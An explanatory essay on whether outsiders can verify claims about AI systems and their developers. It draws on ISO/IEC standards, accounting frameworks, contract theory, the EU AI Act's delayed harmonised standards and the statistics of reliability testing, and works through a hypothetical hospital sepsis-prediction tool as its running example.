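# Verifiability and trustworthy AI: whether third parties can check that AI systems and their makers meet quality and reliability standards

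## What does it mean for conduct to be verifiable?

*Trustworthiness* (2022), an information technology vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The requirement of verifiability departs from everyday usage, in which a trustworthy person behaves well even when nobody is looking. Under the ISO/IEC definition, a company that behaves well is trustworthy only if others can check that it does.

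A claim or requirement is verifiable if competent, independent people can check it against evidence and reach broadly the same conclusion. Verifiability matters for artificial intelligence because the companies that build AI systems know far more about them than anyone else does. A developer may state that its product is accurate, or that its staff tested the product for dangerous uses before release, but customers, regulators and the public often have only that statement to rely on.

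Suppose a hospital is choosing software to predict which patients will develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) within the next day. The vendor says its tool is "90% accurate". The hospital's managers want to check this claim, but first they have to work out what evidence would show whether it is true.

### The definition and its notes

The ISO/IEC definition is broad because it draws on other committees' work and had to serve every field that uses information technology. An advisory group collected that work and distilled its common elements between December 2018 and September 2019, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Trustworthiness* (2026), the public page of the working group in charge. The working group's fuller account of the concept, ISO/IEC 31303, was still a draft out for ballot in October 2026.

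Much of the definition's meaning therefore depends on four notes that ISO/IEC attach to it. According to one note, the relevant characteristics depend on the context, the product and the technology. Another gives fifteen examples, including accuracy, safety, privacy, quality and reliability. Quality is the degree to which an object's characteristics fulfil requirements. Reliability is the ability to perform as required without failure, over a given period and under given conditions, which include the mode of operation and the state of maintenance. The vendor gives no period or conditions for its "90% accurate" claim. It is also unclear what the tool's predictions should agree with, since ISO/IEC define accuracy as closeness to the true values or to values "accepted as being true". Doctors can disagree about which patients had sepsis, so someone has to decide whose diagnoses to accept as true.

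According to the last of the notes, verifiability includes measurability and demonstrability by objective evidence. Demonstrability covers properties that can't naturally be expressed as a number. For example, dated case files can demonstrate that the vendor investigates complaints, which no instrument can measure.

ISO/IEC apply the term to organisations as well as to products, services and data, so it also covers conduct. Suppose the vendor promises to retest its tool after every software update. To check whether the vendor keeps that promise, somebody needs records of what its staff did, because even a perfect measurement of the tool's accuracy today would not show whether they retested it after each update.

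Verifiability is part of the definition, while transparency is one of the fifteen examples. A vendor could therefore keep its test records private and still satisfy the definition, if a suitable outsider could examine them. The notes do not specify who counts as a suitable outsider or how convincing the evidence has to be. Accountants, engineers and economists had worked on those questions for decades before the standards committees adopted the term. Whether checking belongs in a definition of trustworthiness at all remains open to dispute.

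### What independent observers could agree on

Investors and lenders are in much the same position as the hospital. Managers can look up whatever they need in the company's own books, but most outsiders cannot demand information from the company and have to rely on its published accounts. The IFRS Foundation's *Conceptual Framework*, which sets out the ideas behind the international accounting standards, therefore defines verifiability in terms of the people who might check. Information is verifiable if different knowledgeable and independent observers "could reach consensus, although not necessarily complete agreement" that it faithfully represents what it purports to represent. The word "could" means that information can be verifiable before anyone has checked it. The information also does not have to be a single figure, because observers can verify a range of possible amounts and their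 probabilities.

The IFRS Foundation distinguishes direct from indirect verification. Counting the cash in a till is direct. Auditors usually verify the value of a shop's inventory indirectly, by checking the inputs and repeating the calculation. For example, a shop buys 100 lamps at €10 each, then another 100 at €12, and sells 150. If it assumes that the oldest lamps sold first (first-in, first-out), the remaining 50 cost €12 each and the inventory is worth €600. An auditor who checks the quantities and invoices and uses the same assumption will also get €600, but one who averages the purchase prices will get €550. Recalculation therefore works only when the auditor and the shop use the same method, and it doesn't test whether they should have used that method.

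The hospital could take either route. It could run the tool on its own wards for a few months and compare each alert with what happened to the patient. Or it could ask the vendor for the records and scoring rule behind the 90% and have an analyst recalculate the figure. The second route is cheaper, but the analyst would get 90% even if every record came from a hospital with very different patients.

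Some statements can't be verified by either route. If the vendor predicts that the tool will reduce deaths next year, no one can check this now, and perhaps no one ever will, because other things on the wards will change too. For forward-looking information like this, the IFRS Foundation normally expects disclosure of the underlying assumptions, the methods used to compile the information, and other factors that support it. Readers can then examine these disclosures and decide whether to use the forecast, though this is much less than verifying it.

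Accountants also rank verifiability lower than ISO/IEC do. In the *Conceptual Framework*, it "enhances" information that is already relevant and faithful, but it cannot compensate for a lack of those qualities. In the case of the sepsis tool, suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis. A program that never raises an alarm is right about the other 900, so any competent auditor would confirm that it is 90% accurate, yet it would miss every patient it was bought to find. Whoever writes the requirement has to account for the fact that a figure that is easy to verify may not be worth knowing.

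### A procedure that ends

In software engineering, supplier and customer draw up a list of requirements before anyone writes the program. IEEE 830, a recommended practice from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, includes verifiability among the qualities of a good list. As Bail (2008) summarised it in *Correlation of Types of Requirements to Verification Methods*, a requirement is verifiable when a finite and cost-effective process exists for showing that the software meets it. Cost also matters in accounting, where the IFRS Foundation treats it as a constraint on all reporting and observes that investors ultimately bear it through lower returns.

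Meyer, in *The charming naïveté of an IEEE standard*, quotes examples of verifiable and unverifiable requirements from the standard's 1998 edition. Requirements such as "works well" and "shall usually happen" are unverifiable because no one can define "well" or "usually". The verifiable example requires a program to produce its output within 20 seconds of an event 60% of the time, and within 30 seconds every time. IEEE considers this verifiable because it uses concrete terms and measurable quantities.

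Meyer, who teaches software engineering, agrees about the vague words but disputes IEEE's classification of "the program shall never enter an infinite loop" as nonverifiable. IEEE's reason was that testing for it is theoretically impossible, but Meyer replies that exhaustive testing is impossible for nearly any requirement. To test fully that a program prints back whatever integer a user types, one would have to type every integer. The 30-second rule can't be fully tested either. A theorem in computer science rules out a general method for deciding, for every possible program, whether it will stop, but one can still prove that a particular program stops. For a loop that counts from one to ten, the proof is trivial.

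Meyer's argument is more convincing. It implies that proof can verify some requirements that no amount of testing could settle. It also implies that a requirement IEEE presented as a model is weaker than it looks, because tests can catch a program taking 31 seconds but cannot prove that it never will.

Bail finds the same asymmetry in a requirement that a system run for an average of 60 days between failures. A test can suggest that the system falls short, but not that it complies. Bail proposes that the supplier and the customer first agree on realistic operating scenarios and on a method of analysis with a stated level of confidence. Engineers then observe failure rates under test, inspect the design for built-in fault tolerance and analyse how the system could fail and with what effects. They use these findings together to support an argument that the system complies. Bail considers a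 requirement verifiable if someone can construct a valid argument of this kind with enough objective evidence, which is less strict than requiring a pass or fail result.

One of his five verification techniques, which he calls process analysis, bears directly on conduct. A reviewer examines how the developers worked, including their intermediate products and records, to see whether they followed the project's required standards and plans. Checking the vendor's promise to retest after each update calls for this technique, because running the tool would reveal little about whether the vendor kept it.

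### What a court can see

Economists who study contracts distinguish what the parties can observe from what an outsider can verify. They ask what happens when the parties disagree and an outsider has to decide, whereas engineers mostly assume that supplier and customer both want an answer. Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1992), in *Renegotiation-Proof Implementation and Time Preferences*, call information nonverifiable when third parties, such as a court, cannot observe it, and they credit the distinction to a 1986 paper by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart.

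*Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Hart and Moore, 1985) gives an early model. A buyer and a seller sign a contract, and both later learn what the good is worth to the buyer, *v*, and what it will cost the seller to supply, *c*, before deciding whether to trade. Trade makes sense whenever *v* is at least as large as *c*, and ideally the contract would make the price depend on both. But a court could not enforce such a clause because it sees neither number. It sees whether the good changed hands, how much the buyer paid and some of the messages the parties exchanged. If no trade took place, it cannot tell which party backed out.

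Leaving the messages aside, the contract can fix only two prices: *p*₁ if trade occurs and *p*₀ if it does not. Each side goes ahead only if trading leaves it no worse off, so trade occurs when

*v* ≥ *p*₁ − *p*₀ ≥ *c*.

Suppose *p*₁ is 100, *p*₀ is zero, and the good turns out to be worth 90 to the buyer and to cost the seller 60. Both parties know a trade would create a gain of 30, but under the contract as written the buyer refuses, and the gain is lost unless they renegotiate.

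A contract can also fail because the parties left out a term they turned out to need. Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), describes a power plant built next to a coal mine. The plant needs pure coal, but there are too many possible impurities for the contract to specify them all in advance. Ten years later, the one that matters turns out to be ash. The mine may be within its rights to deliver coal with a high ash content, even though both sides can see the problem. Similarly, a hospital's nurses might notice that sepsis alerts arrive too late to help, and the vendor's engineers might find the same delay in their logs. If the contract promises 90% accuracy but has no term about timing, this shared knowledge won't help the hospital in court.

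Something that both parties can observe can become verifiable if somebody without a stake keeps a record of it. Hart and Moore illustrate this with messages between the parties to a contract. A person who receives an awkward letter by ordinary post can deny that it ever came, but the denial fails if the message was a telegram and an honest telegraph company kept a copy. The sender and the recipient know the same things in both cases, yet Hart and Moore found that the best contract is very sensitive to which system is in use. Similarly, an AI vendor can deny an error more easily if its error logs stay on its own servers than if they go straight to an outside body.

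Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed that, in theory, a well-designed contract could make the parties reveal the truth even when the court knows nothing. In Hart's version, the mine's manager announces her cost, say 100. The power plant may accept the figure or challenge it by naming a lower one, say 80. After a challenge, the manager pays a large fine to a third party and gets an offer to supply coal at 90. If she accepts, she reveals that she overstated her cost, since at a true cost of 100 she would be selling at a loss, and the plant collects the fine. If she declines, the plant pays a fine instead. Because she can foresee these outcomes, she tells the truth from the start. Hart replies that he knows of no contract that uses such a scheme, eighteen years after the two published it. He concludes that real people are not as rational as the theory assumes. His reply matters to anyone designing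 checks, because a hospital can't use a procedure that works only among perfect reasoners, just as it can't use one that costs too much.

### Four conditions

Together, these accounts make verifiability depend on four conditions: a stated requirement, evidence that bears on it, a competent and independent checker, and an affordable procedure. Not every account spells out all four. The IEEE test, for instance, has no checker, and the court in Hart and Moore's model is independent but badly informed. But if any of these conditions is missing, the check cannot go ahead or its result will not convince an outsider.

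The hospital's managers could begin by replacing "90% accurate" with a claim such as "for at least 90% of adult patients admitted between January and June, the presence or absence of an alert matches the diagnosis that two doctors later reach without having seen the alerts." The evidence would be the tool's logs and the patients' charts, which the vendor must have had no chance to edit. The checker needs to understand statistics and sepsis, and should have no stake in the result. The cost is easy to underestimate. If each doctor takes ten minutes over a chart, 1,000 patients require about 333 hours of medical work. A hospital might pay for that once, before a large purchase, but probably not after every software update.

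The rewritten requirement is verifiable, but it is still a poor one because the program that never raises an alarm could meet it. A requirement can satisfy all four conditions without being worth checking, since they concern only whether a check is possible.

### Who does the checking

Standards bodies classify checks by the checker's relation to what is being checked. A vendor's test of its own tool is a first-party check. A trial run by a hospital as the vendor's customer is a second-party check. A third-party check is done by someone independent of both. Economists use "third party" more loosely, for anyone outside the contract. The stricter sense matters here because a hospital that has already spent its budget on a tool may be reluctant to publish bad results, and because patients, who are neither vendor nor customer, have to rely on other people's checks.

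Verification is compatible with all three. *Verification (glossary)*, an entry in the systems engineering reference work SEBoK, reproduces an ISO/IEC definition of verification as confirming through objective evidence that specified requirements have been fulfilled. A second definition in the same entry, from project management, adds that verification is often an internal process. A vendor who says "we have verified this" may therefore be telling the truth without offering the hospital any independent check.

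Evaluation means measuring or describing a system's properties, whether or not anyone has set a requirement. If an analyst runs the tool on last year's records and finds that it is right in 87% of cases, she has evaluated it. If the contract requires 90%, checking the 87% against that requirement is verification, and the tool fails. Many published test results for AI systems are evaluations in this sense, because they include no threshold that the system had to reach. An audit is a larger, systematic examination in which a qualified party gathers evidence and states a conclusion about claims or compliance.

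Conformity assessment means showing that something fulfils specified requirements, whether by testing, inspection, audit or certification. Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product, process or organisation fulfils them. People often confuse it with accreditation, which concerns the assessor. If a laboratory finds that the sepsis tool meets the written requirement, it can certify the tool. An accreditation body examines the laboratory and formally recognises that it is competent and impartial for that kind of work. A certificate from an accredited laboratory therefore gives the hospital some reason to believe the result, but no reason to think the requirement was sensible. The program that never raises an alarm could in principle obtain the same certificate.

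### Verifiable claims about AI

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) applied this way of thinking to AI developers. The report came out of a workshop in April 2019, and its contributors worked at AI companies, universities and research institutes. By then, more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but these were not binding, and outsiders had few ways to check whether developers followed them. The report compares AI to air travel, where passengers rely on the technologies, laws and institutions around aircraft safety rather than on the manufacturer's publicity.

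Brundage and colleagues define verifiable claims as "falsifiable statements" whose likelihood of being true can be assessed with evidence and arguments. They distinguish this from formal verification, in which a mathematician or a computer proves a technical statement with certainty under given assumptions. Most claims about AI development will never meet that standard. The report's examples range from a developer's promise to follow its own data-use rules, which an auditor could compare with records, to a promise to act in line with society's interests, which an auditor would have almost no way to check. Brundage and colleagues criticize claims about AI for often being too vague to assess with the information available.

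To connect evidence to a conclusion, they draw on safety engineering in the nuclear, aviation and defence industries, where practitioners set out claims, arguments and evidence separately. In the hospital example, the claim might be that the tool is safe to use on adult wards next winter, and the evidence is the chart review from January to June. The argument is the explanation of why results from those months should hold for next winter's patients and for the software version then in use. If nobody can supply that explanation, the link between evidence and claim is an assumption, and setting out the case this way at least lets others see it.

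Brundage and colleagues group the means of supporting claims under three headings.

- **Institutional mechanisms** shape people's incentives or make their behaviour easier to see. They include third-party audits, "red team" exercises in which people play the attacker and hunt for flaws, rewards for outsiders who report bias or safety problems, and the sharing of information about incidents.
- **Software mechanisms** produce evidence about particular systems. Audit trails record how developers built and deployed a system, interpretability research tries to make its workings understandable, and privacy-preserving machine learning gives promises about personal data some technical backing.
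- **Hardware mechanisms** range from chips with security features to precise measurement of the computing power that a project consumed. Public funding of computing power for academics also belongs here, since university researchers cannot test claims about very large systems that they cannot afford to run.

They argue for third-party auditing because the other mechanisms leave a conflict unresolved. Developers have legitimate reasons to protect trade secrets, personal data and details that would help people misuse a system, but they can also use those reasons as an excuse to avoid scrutiny. An auditor with privileged and secured access can examine the material without publishing it. In 2020 the field had no established techniques for such audits, so the report recommended only a task force to study how to conduct them and who should pay.

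Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some important claims cannot be verified, and that trustworthiness also depends on a developer's values, its dealings with the communities it affects and the recourse it offers to people it harms. The ISO/IEC definition measures an organisation against its stakeholders' expectations, whereas Brundage and colleagues call an actor "trustworthy" if it routinely gives sufficient evidence for the claims it makes. A vendor could do well on the second measure by claiming very little. Their partial answer is that better verification mechanisms also let other people make more specific demands. For example, a hospital that knows a blinded chart review is feasible does not have to accept "90% accurate". It can write its own requirement, including how early the alerts must arrive, and make the purchase depend on the result of the review.

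## What must a standard say before an outsider can check it?

A standard has to be more general than a requirement a hospital writes for its own wards. It has to serve vendors, buyers and auditors who may never meet, so its wording must settle in advance what they would otherwise argue about. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) points out that a specification has to define trustworthy behaviour clearly before anyone can verify a system against it. The paper's survey of the field found that some qualities people want from autonomous systems, including fairness and adaptability, still lacked adequate standards.

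### Filling in the blanks in "reliable"

Suppose a standard requires that "the system shall be reliable". Chance and colleagues, like ISO/IEC, tie reliability to specified functions, conditions and periods, and somebody has to fill in each of those blanks. For the sepsis tool, a completed version might read:

> Version 4.2 shall alert staff at least three hours before onset for at least 80% of adult ward patients who develop sepsis, and shall raise an alert for no more than 10% of those who do not. The evidence shall support both figures with 95% confidence and shall cover every adult admitted to the wards between 1 January and 30 June.

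As before, two doctors who have not seen the alerts would decide from the charts who developed sepsis, and when.

| Addition | In the example | What a checker can now do |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Alert staff three hours before onset | Sort each case into success or failure, and count a late alert as a miss |
| Population | Adults on the wards | Pull the right charts, and reject results from children or intensive care |
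| Metric | Share of sepsis cases caught; share of other patients flagged | Calculate the same figures as any other checker with the same charts |
| Threshold | At least 80%; at most 10% | Return a pass or a fail |
| Confidence level | 95% | Judge whether luck could explain a pass |
| Software version | 4.2 | Exclude results that came from an older or newer release |
| Time period | January to June | Know when to stop counting, and prevent the vendor from choosing its best month |

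A program that never raises an alarm fails the new metric because it catches no sepsis cases, and one that raises an alarm for every patient fails because it flags all the healthy ones.

The confidence level, the least intuitive addition, is needed because a tool can reach the required rate by luck. Suppose 100 patients develop sepsis during the six months. A tool that catches only 75% of cases in the long run still has about a 15% chance of catching 80 or more of those 100. To show a rate of at least 80% with 95% confidence, the tool has to catch at least 87 of them. If only 20 patients develop sepsis, even a good tool may fail.

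Every addition also narrows what a pass means. A hospital reading the result learns nothing about children, about version 4.3 or about July. A committee writing for a whole industry therefore has good reason to leave some details unspecified. It could do so honestly by borrowing from NASA's checklist for writing requirements, under which engineers mark each incomplete requirement as "to be determined" and keep a full list of those marks alongside the requirements. For example, the standard could leave the threshold open but state who must set it and where they must publish it.

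"Reliable" may also need several requirements instead of one. The European Defence Agency starts from an ISO/IEC definition of reliability as consistent intended behaviour and results, and lists five things to evaluate:

- performance on data similar to the training data
- performance on data that varies somewhat from it
- the ability to recognise data that is very different
- the quality of the system's estimates of its own confidence
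- resistance to inputs that an adversary has altered

The sepsis requirement above covers little of this. A tool could meet that requirement on the wards where its vendor developed it and then do badly in a hospital with older patients or different blood tests. Each of the five would need its own metric and threshold before a checker could decide whether a tool passes.

### Standards for products and standards for procedures

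A standard can set requirements for what a product does or for how an organisation works. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, does the latter. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and reviews through which an organisation controls its work on AI. An outside auditor checks compliance by reading records and interviewing staff. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the bodies that carry out these outside audits.

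A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is evidence that an auditor found the required procedures in place in the part of the organisation that the certificate covers, but not that any particular product works well. Suppose the sepsis vendor has a procedure for setting a target, testing against it and recording the result. If the target is to catch 60% of cases and the tool catches 61%, the procedure has worked as written, even though the tool misses 39 of every 100 cases.

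Such certificates still have some value. The vendor's promise to retest after every update concerns conduct, and a management-system audit is a natural way to check it. Product results also go out of date quickly. A test of version 4.2 may be irrelevant once version 4.3 is released, whereas a good procedure for testing releases covers both. The same procedural requirements can also apply to a hospital supplier and a bank, but no single accuracy figure could suit both.

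ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems, defines characteristics such as robustness, transparency and how far users can control the system, so that buyer and vendor mean the same thing by them. Its first edition dates from 2023, and Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government, lists it among the standards under development in July 2026. The same list includes ISO/IEC 4213, on measuring the performance of systems that classify, predict numbers or make recommendations. ISO/IEC 24029-3, a draft circulated for comment (ISO/IEC, 2025), covers statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind most current AI.

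These documents help with the metric column of the sepsis requirement. They provide a vocabulary and a measuring method but don't set the level a product must reach. A certificate that mentions ISO/IEC 25059 therefore means little until the reader knows which targets the product had to meet and who chose them. If the targets were those in the sepsis requirement, the certificate would be evidence that version 4.2 reached a stated level for stated patients over six months. It would not show the hospital whether the vendor investigates complaints or will test the next version.

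### "An appropriate level of accuracy"

The European Union faced the same problem when it wrote its 2024 AI Act. The Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies.

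"Appropriate" and "as possible" fail IEEE's test, as "works well" does. Lawmakers could hardly have replaced them with a number, because a figure that suits a sepsis alarm would make no sense for software that sorts job applications. Article 15 instead asks the European Commission, the EU's executive, to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

One sentence in the article requires providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, to declare a system's accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. This requirement is much easier to check, because an outsider can read the declared figure and test the system against it. But unless something else constrains the choice, the provider decides what to declare, so the vendor of the program that never raises an alarm could truthfully declare 90% accuracy.

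The EU planned to make such duties concrete through harmonised standards. The European Commission requests these from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, reviews the results and, if satisfied, publishes references to them in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a referenced standard then gets a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who must disprove conformity. The standard's wording therefore matters. If a standard on accuracy let each provider choose its own threshold, an authority that thought the threshold too low would have to prove that the provider had broken the law.

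The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including accuracy and robustness. CEN and CENELEC were due to finish by August 2025, but Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that April that the work would probably run into 2026. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, attributes the delay partly to the need for agreement within an unusually large and diverse committee. He also observes that the regulator wanted standards in areas with "no existing state of the art". CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the two bodies adopted an exceptional package of measures, including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed texts. The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's 2026 amendment to the Act, cites the late standards in its recitals and postpones the duties on high-risk systems.

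The first standard to appear, EN 18286, covers procedures. CEN and CENELEC published it in July 2026, and it sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, the subject of Article 17 of the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists 14 October 2026 as its effective date as a harmonised standard. The Commission had wanted a new text because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the system that the Act requires. A provider that follows EN 18286 can now claim a presumption of conformity for its quality management system, but the standard does not settle whether the provider's product is accurate enough.

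Work on accuracy and robustness is much further behind. Guides from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, direct readers to a draft called prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and Robustness". By July 2026, Portail Qualité listed a draft on transparency under that number and no general standard for accuracy or robustness, although it listed one on evaluating computer vision. Project pages from DIN, the German standards body, give 4 August 2026 as the start date for two separate parts of the *AI trustworthiness framework*, one on accuracy and one on robustness. By then the committee had already sent out its drafts on risk management and logging for comment. AESIA's guides offer practical advice in the meantime, but they are not binding. An outsider who wants to know whether a sepsis tool has an "appropriate" level of accuracy under the Act still has no harmonised standard to check it against.

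Whoever sets the missing threshold will be deciding, among other things, how many missed patients are acceptable. Experts join the drafting committee through their national standards bodies, while Commission officials attend meetings but don't draft. In November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request would not supply a threshold, but outsiders can argue about one more easily if they can see how the committee arrived at it.

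### Ninety-five methods and no instructions

Certifiers who did not want to wait for clearer standards had to choose their own methods. *AI Assessment in Practice*, by Forster, Schilling and colleagues, describes a certification scheme developed with CertX, a Swiss certification company. The team analysed 38 laws, standards and guidance documents and found that the legal requirements and technical standards gave no clear instructions on which methods and metrics to use. They therefore reviewed 95 technical methods for assessing properties such as transparency, reliability, robustness and security.

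Many of these methods already existed as free software, but their developers had mostly worked without regard to regulation, so it was unclear whether the tools suited compliance work. For reliability assessment, Forster and colleagues identified more than 55 metrics and selected 35 of them, along with 50 methods, for practical trials. They chose methods based on relevance, running time, computing needs and whether the method could work with the information available. These criteria are sensible for a certifier with a budget, but they can exclude an important test because it is slow or needs a lot of computing.

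The scheme divides each quality into objectives and gives each objective one or more "means of compliance", the things an applicant must do or document to meet it. Reliability has 36 objectives and 105 means of compliance, while safety has 2 objectives and 6 means of compliance. One objective requires the applicant to define metrics for performance and reliability. To comply, the applicant must choose and justify suitable metrics for each task and state the performance it expects on its training, validation and test data.

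This improves on "the system shall be reliable". The sepsis vendor would have to commit to a metric and a figure, and the certifier could run the tool and compare the results. The certifier could also question the vendor's reasons for choosing that metric. But the vendor would still propose the pass mark, so how demanding the standard was would depend on the vendor. Two competent certifiers might also disagree about whether the vendor's reasons were good enough.

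Forster and colleagues tried their workflow on two computer vision systems, one that classifies skin lesions and one that detects vehicles on construction sites. They expect large language models to need new requirements and methods, because their output depends heavily on context and is hard to quantify.

They began with reliability and transparency because technical checks for these were easier to automate. Human oversight came later and proved harder. They left fairness for a future stage, noting that no fairness metric is universally accepted. This order is understandable, but a patient from a group that the tool serves badly might have put fairness first.

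### The accountants' quarrel over relevance

Accountants have argued for years about whether to favour information that is easy to check. If a company bought a field in 1970, any auditor can confirm the price from the deed, but an investor would rather know what the field is worth now, which takes an estimate. Under the older international accounting framework, relevance and reliability could conflict in this way, and standard-setters sometimes had to trade one against the other.

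In 2010 the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which writes the IFRS Foundation's accounting standards, replaced "reliability" with "faithful representation" and ranked verifiability as only an "enhancing" quality. The board explained in its Basis for Conclusions that many important forward-looking estimates, such as expected cash flows, cannot be directly verified, and that leaving them out would make financial reports much less useful. Under the 2010 text, an estimate could be faithful if the company clearly described it as an estimate, explained the nature and limits of the estimating process, and made no errors in choosing or applying that process.

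The IASB had presented the change from reliability to faithful representation as largely a matter of wording. Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Getting a better framework* sets out the critics' reply that a change of wording alone would not have removed the trade-off. As recently as 2003, the US Securities and Exchange Commission had called managing such trade-offs a key responsibility of standard-setters.

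Their second complaint concerns uncertainty. The older framework accepted that some things, such as the goodwill a company builds through its own reputation, were too uncertain to record in the accounts. The critics found that this limit had little effect in practice. They list ten accounting standards that made reliable measurement a condition for recording an item, and only one of them concluded that some items might not meet it.

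The critics also object to defining verifiability as consensus among observers. Competent accountants might agree that a company used a proper method to estimate the value of its oil reserves, even though the true value was highly uncertain. The critics would rather require a reasonable level of certainty about the amount itself. They cite an IASB discussion paper which reported that users did not find fair values for oil reserves useful because the measurements were so unreliable. They also argue that because financial statements must be audited, the information in them must be verifiable to some degree.

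The IASB conceded part of this in its 2018 framework, which again discusses the trade-off between relevance and faithful representation but leaves verifiability's rank unchanged. The IFRS Foundation also acknowledges in the framework that financial reports rest largely on "estimates, judgements and models".

Applied to AI, the IASB's reasoning would favour standards that cover what matters even where no agreed test exists. For example, nurses who rely on sepsis alerts might become slower to notice the signs themselves. A standard could require the vendor to estimate this effect, publish its method and explain the uncertainty. An auditor could then check that the vendor had followed the method. However, a carefully documented but badly wrong estimate would pass.

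The critics' reasoning implies that such an estimate should stay off the certificate until checkers can measure the effect with reasonable certainty. Buyers could then put more trust in what the certificate did cover. But a committee that followed this rule strictly might certify logs, procedures and average accuracy for years without examining nurses' attention. The ISO/IEC definition of trustworthiness is closer to the critics' position because it makes verifiability essential.

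The critics have the better argument about certificates, because a buyer who sees only that a tool passed cannot tell a measured result from a guess, but the IASB is more persuasive on disclosure. A standard for sepsis tools could therefore certify the share of cases caught and require the vendor to publish its estimate of the effect on nurses separately, with the uncertainty stated. This may not be enough. The critics cite research that found information in the notes to the accounts has less predictive value than information in the main statements, and a busy hospital manager may never read past the certificate.

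## How much testing does it take to verify a reliability claim?

A checker can use 100 sepsis cases to test whether a tool catches 80% of them. Reliability claims often concern much rarer failures, which take far more testing. Suppose the vendor also promises that its tool will fail to return a risk score for fewer than one in 1,000 patients with complete records. Anyone can recognise a missing score, so the promise is clear enough to check. But the hospital still has to work out how many patients it must run through the tool, with no missing scores, before the results support the promise.

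### The zero-failure rule

The simplest test is to run the tool on *n* patients and accept the claim only if it never fails. Let *p* be the failure rate that the vendor promises to stay below. A tool that fails at exactly that rate gets through one patient with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent patients with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The hospital wants such a tool to have little chance of passing. If it wants confidence *C*, that chance must be no more than 1 − *C*:

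(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*).

At 95% confidence, the numerator is about −3. For small *p*, the denominator is close to −*p*, so *n* is roughly 3/*p*.

| Claimed limit on the failure rate | Trials needed with no failures (95% confidence) | Trials needed if one failure is allowed |
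|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

The last column uses the probability of seeing at most one failure, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. The hospital has to choose its column before it starts testing. If it plans for 2,995 patients but would extend the test to 4,740 after one failure, a tool that fails once per 1,000 patients has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

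The 95% means that a tool whose failure rate is at or above the limit had at most a 5% chance of passing. It doesn't mean that a tool that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the requirement. Good tools can also fail the test. One that fails on one patient in 2,000, half the claimed rate, has a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 patients without a failure. A vendor who wants to be reasonably sure of passing needs a tool that fails much less often than claimed, or a longer test that allows several failures.

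### Four assumptions

This arithmetic is correct only if the trials are independent, the test cases have the same mix as cases in real use, the system stays the same throughout, and the grader makes no mistakes.

Test cases can easily fail to be independent, because one fault can affect many of them. If the tool returns no scores whenever the laboratory's network goes down, a single outage may affect 40 patients. A hospital that tests the tool on 3,000 patients in a month without an outage has learned a lot about how the tool handles individual records, but it has only one month of evidence about network outages.

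The mix of cases matters because a system's failure rate depends on the setting in which it is used. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and that engineers had no way to predict one site's reliability from another's. Random sampling also offers no protection against people who deliberately look for failures. A chatbot might give a dangerous answer to one ordinary question in a million, but give one every time to a user who has found the right wording.

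The hospital also can't simply carry on counting if the tool fails on patient 2,000 and the vendor fixes the bug, because the fix may have introduced a new fault. For safety-critical software, Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the program for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. At 20 patients a day, testing on 2,995 patients takes five months, so a vendor that updates its tool every quarter would never complete the test on live patients.

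Missing scores are easy to count, but it is much harder to tell whether a diagnosis or a legal summary is right. A grader who overlooks some failures makes any system look more reliable than it is.

### One failure in a billion hours

US aviation guidance has long asked for fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, according to a calculation cited by Littlewood and Strigini. But by the zero-failure rule, demonstrating the rate with 95% confidence takes about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine.

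Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made similar calculations at NASA for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and flight computers of this kind were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten.

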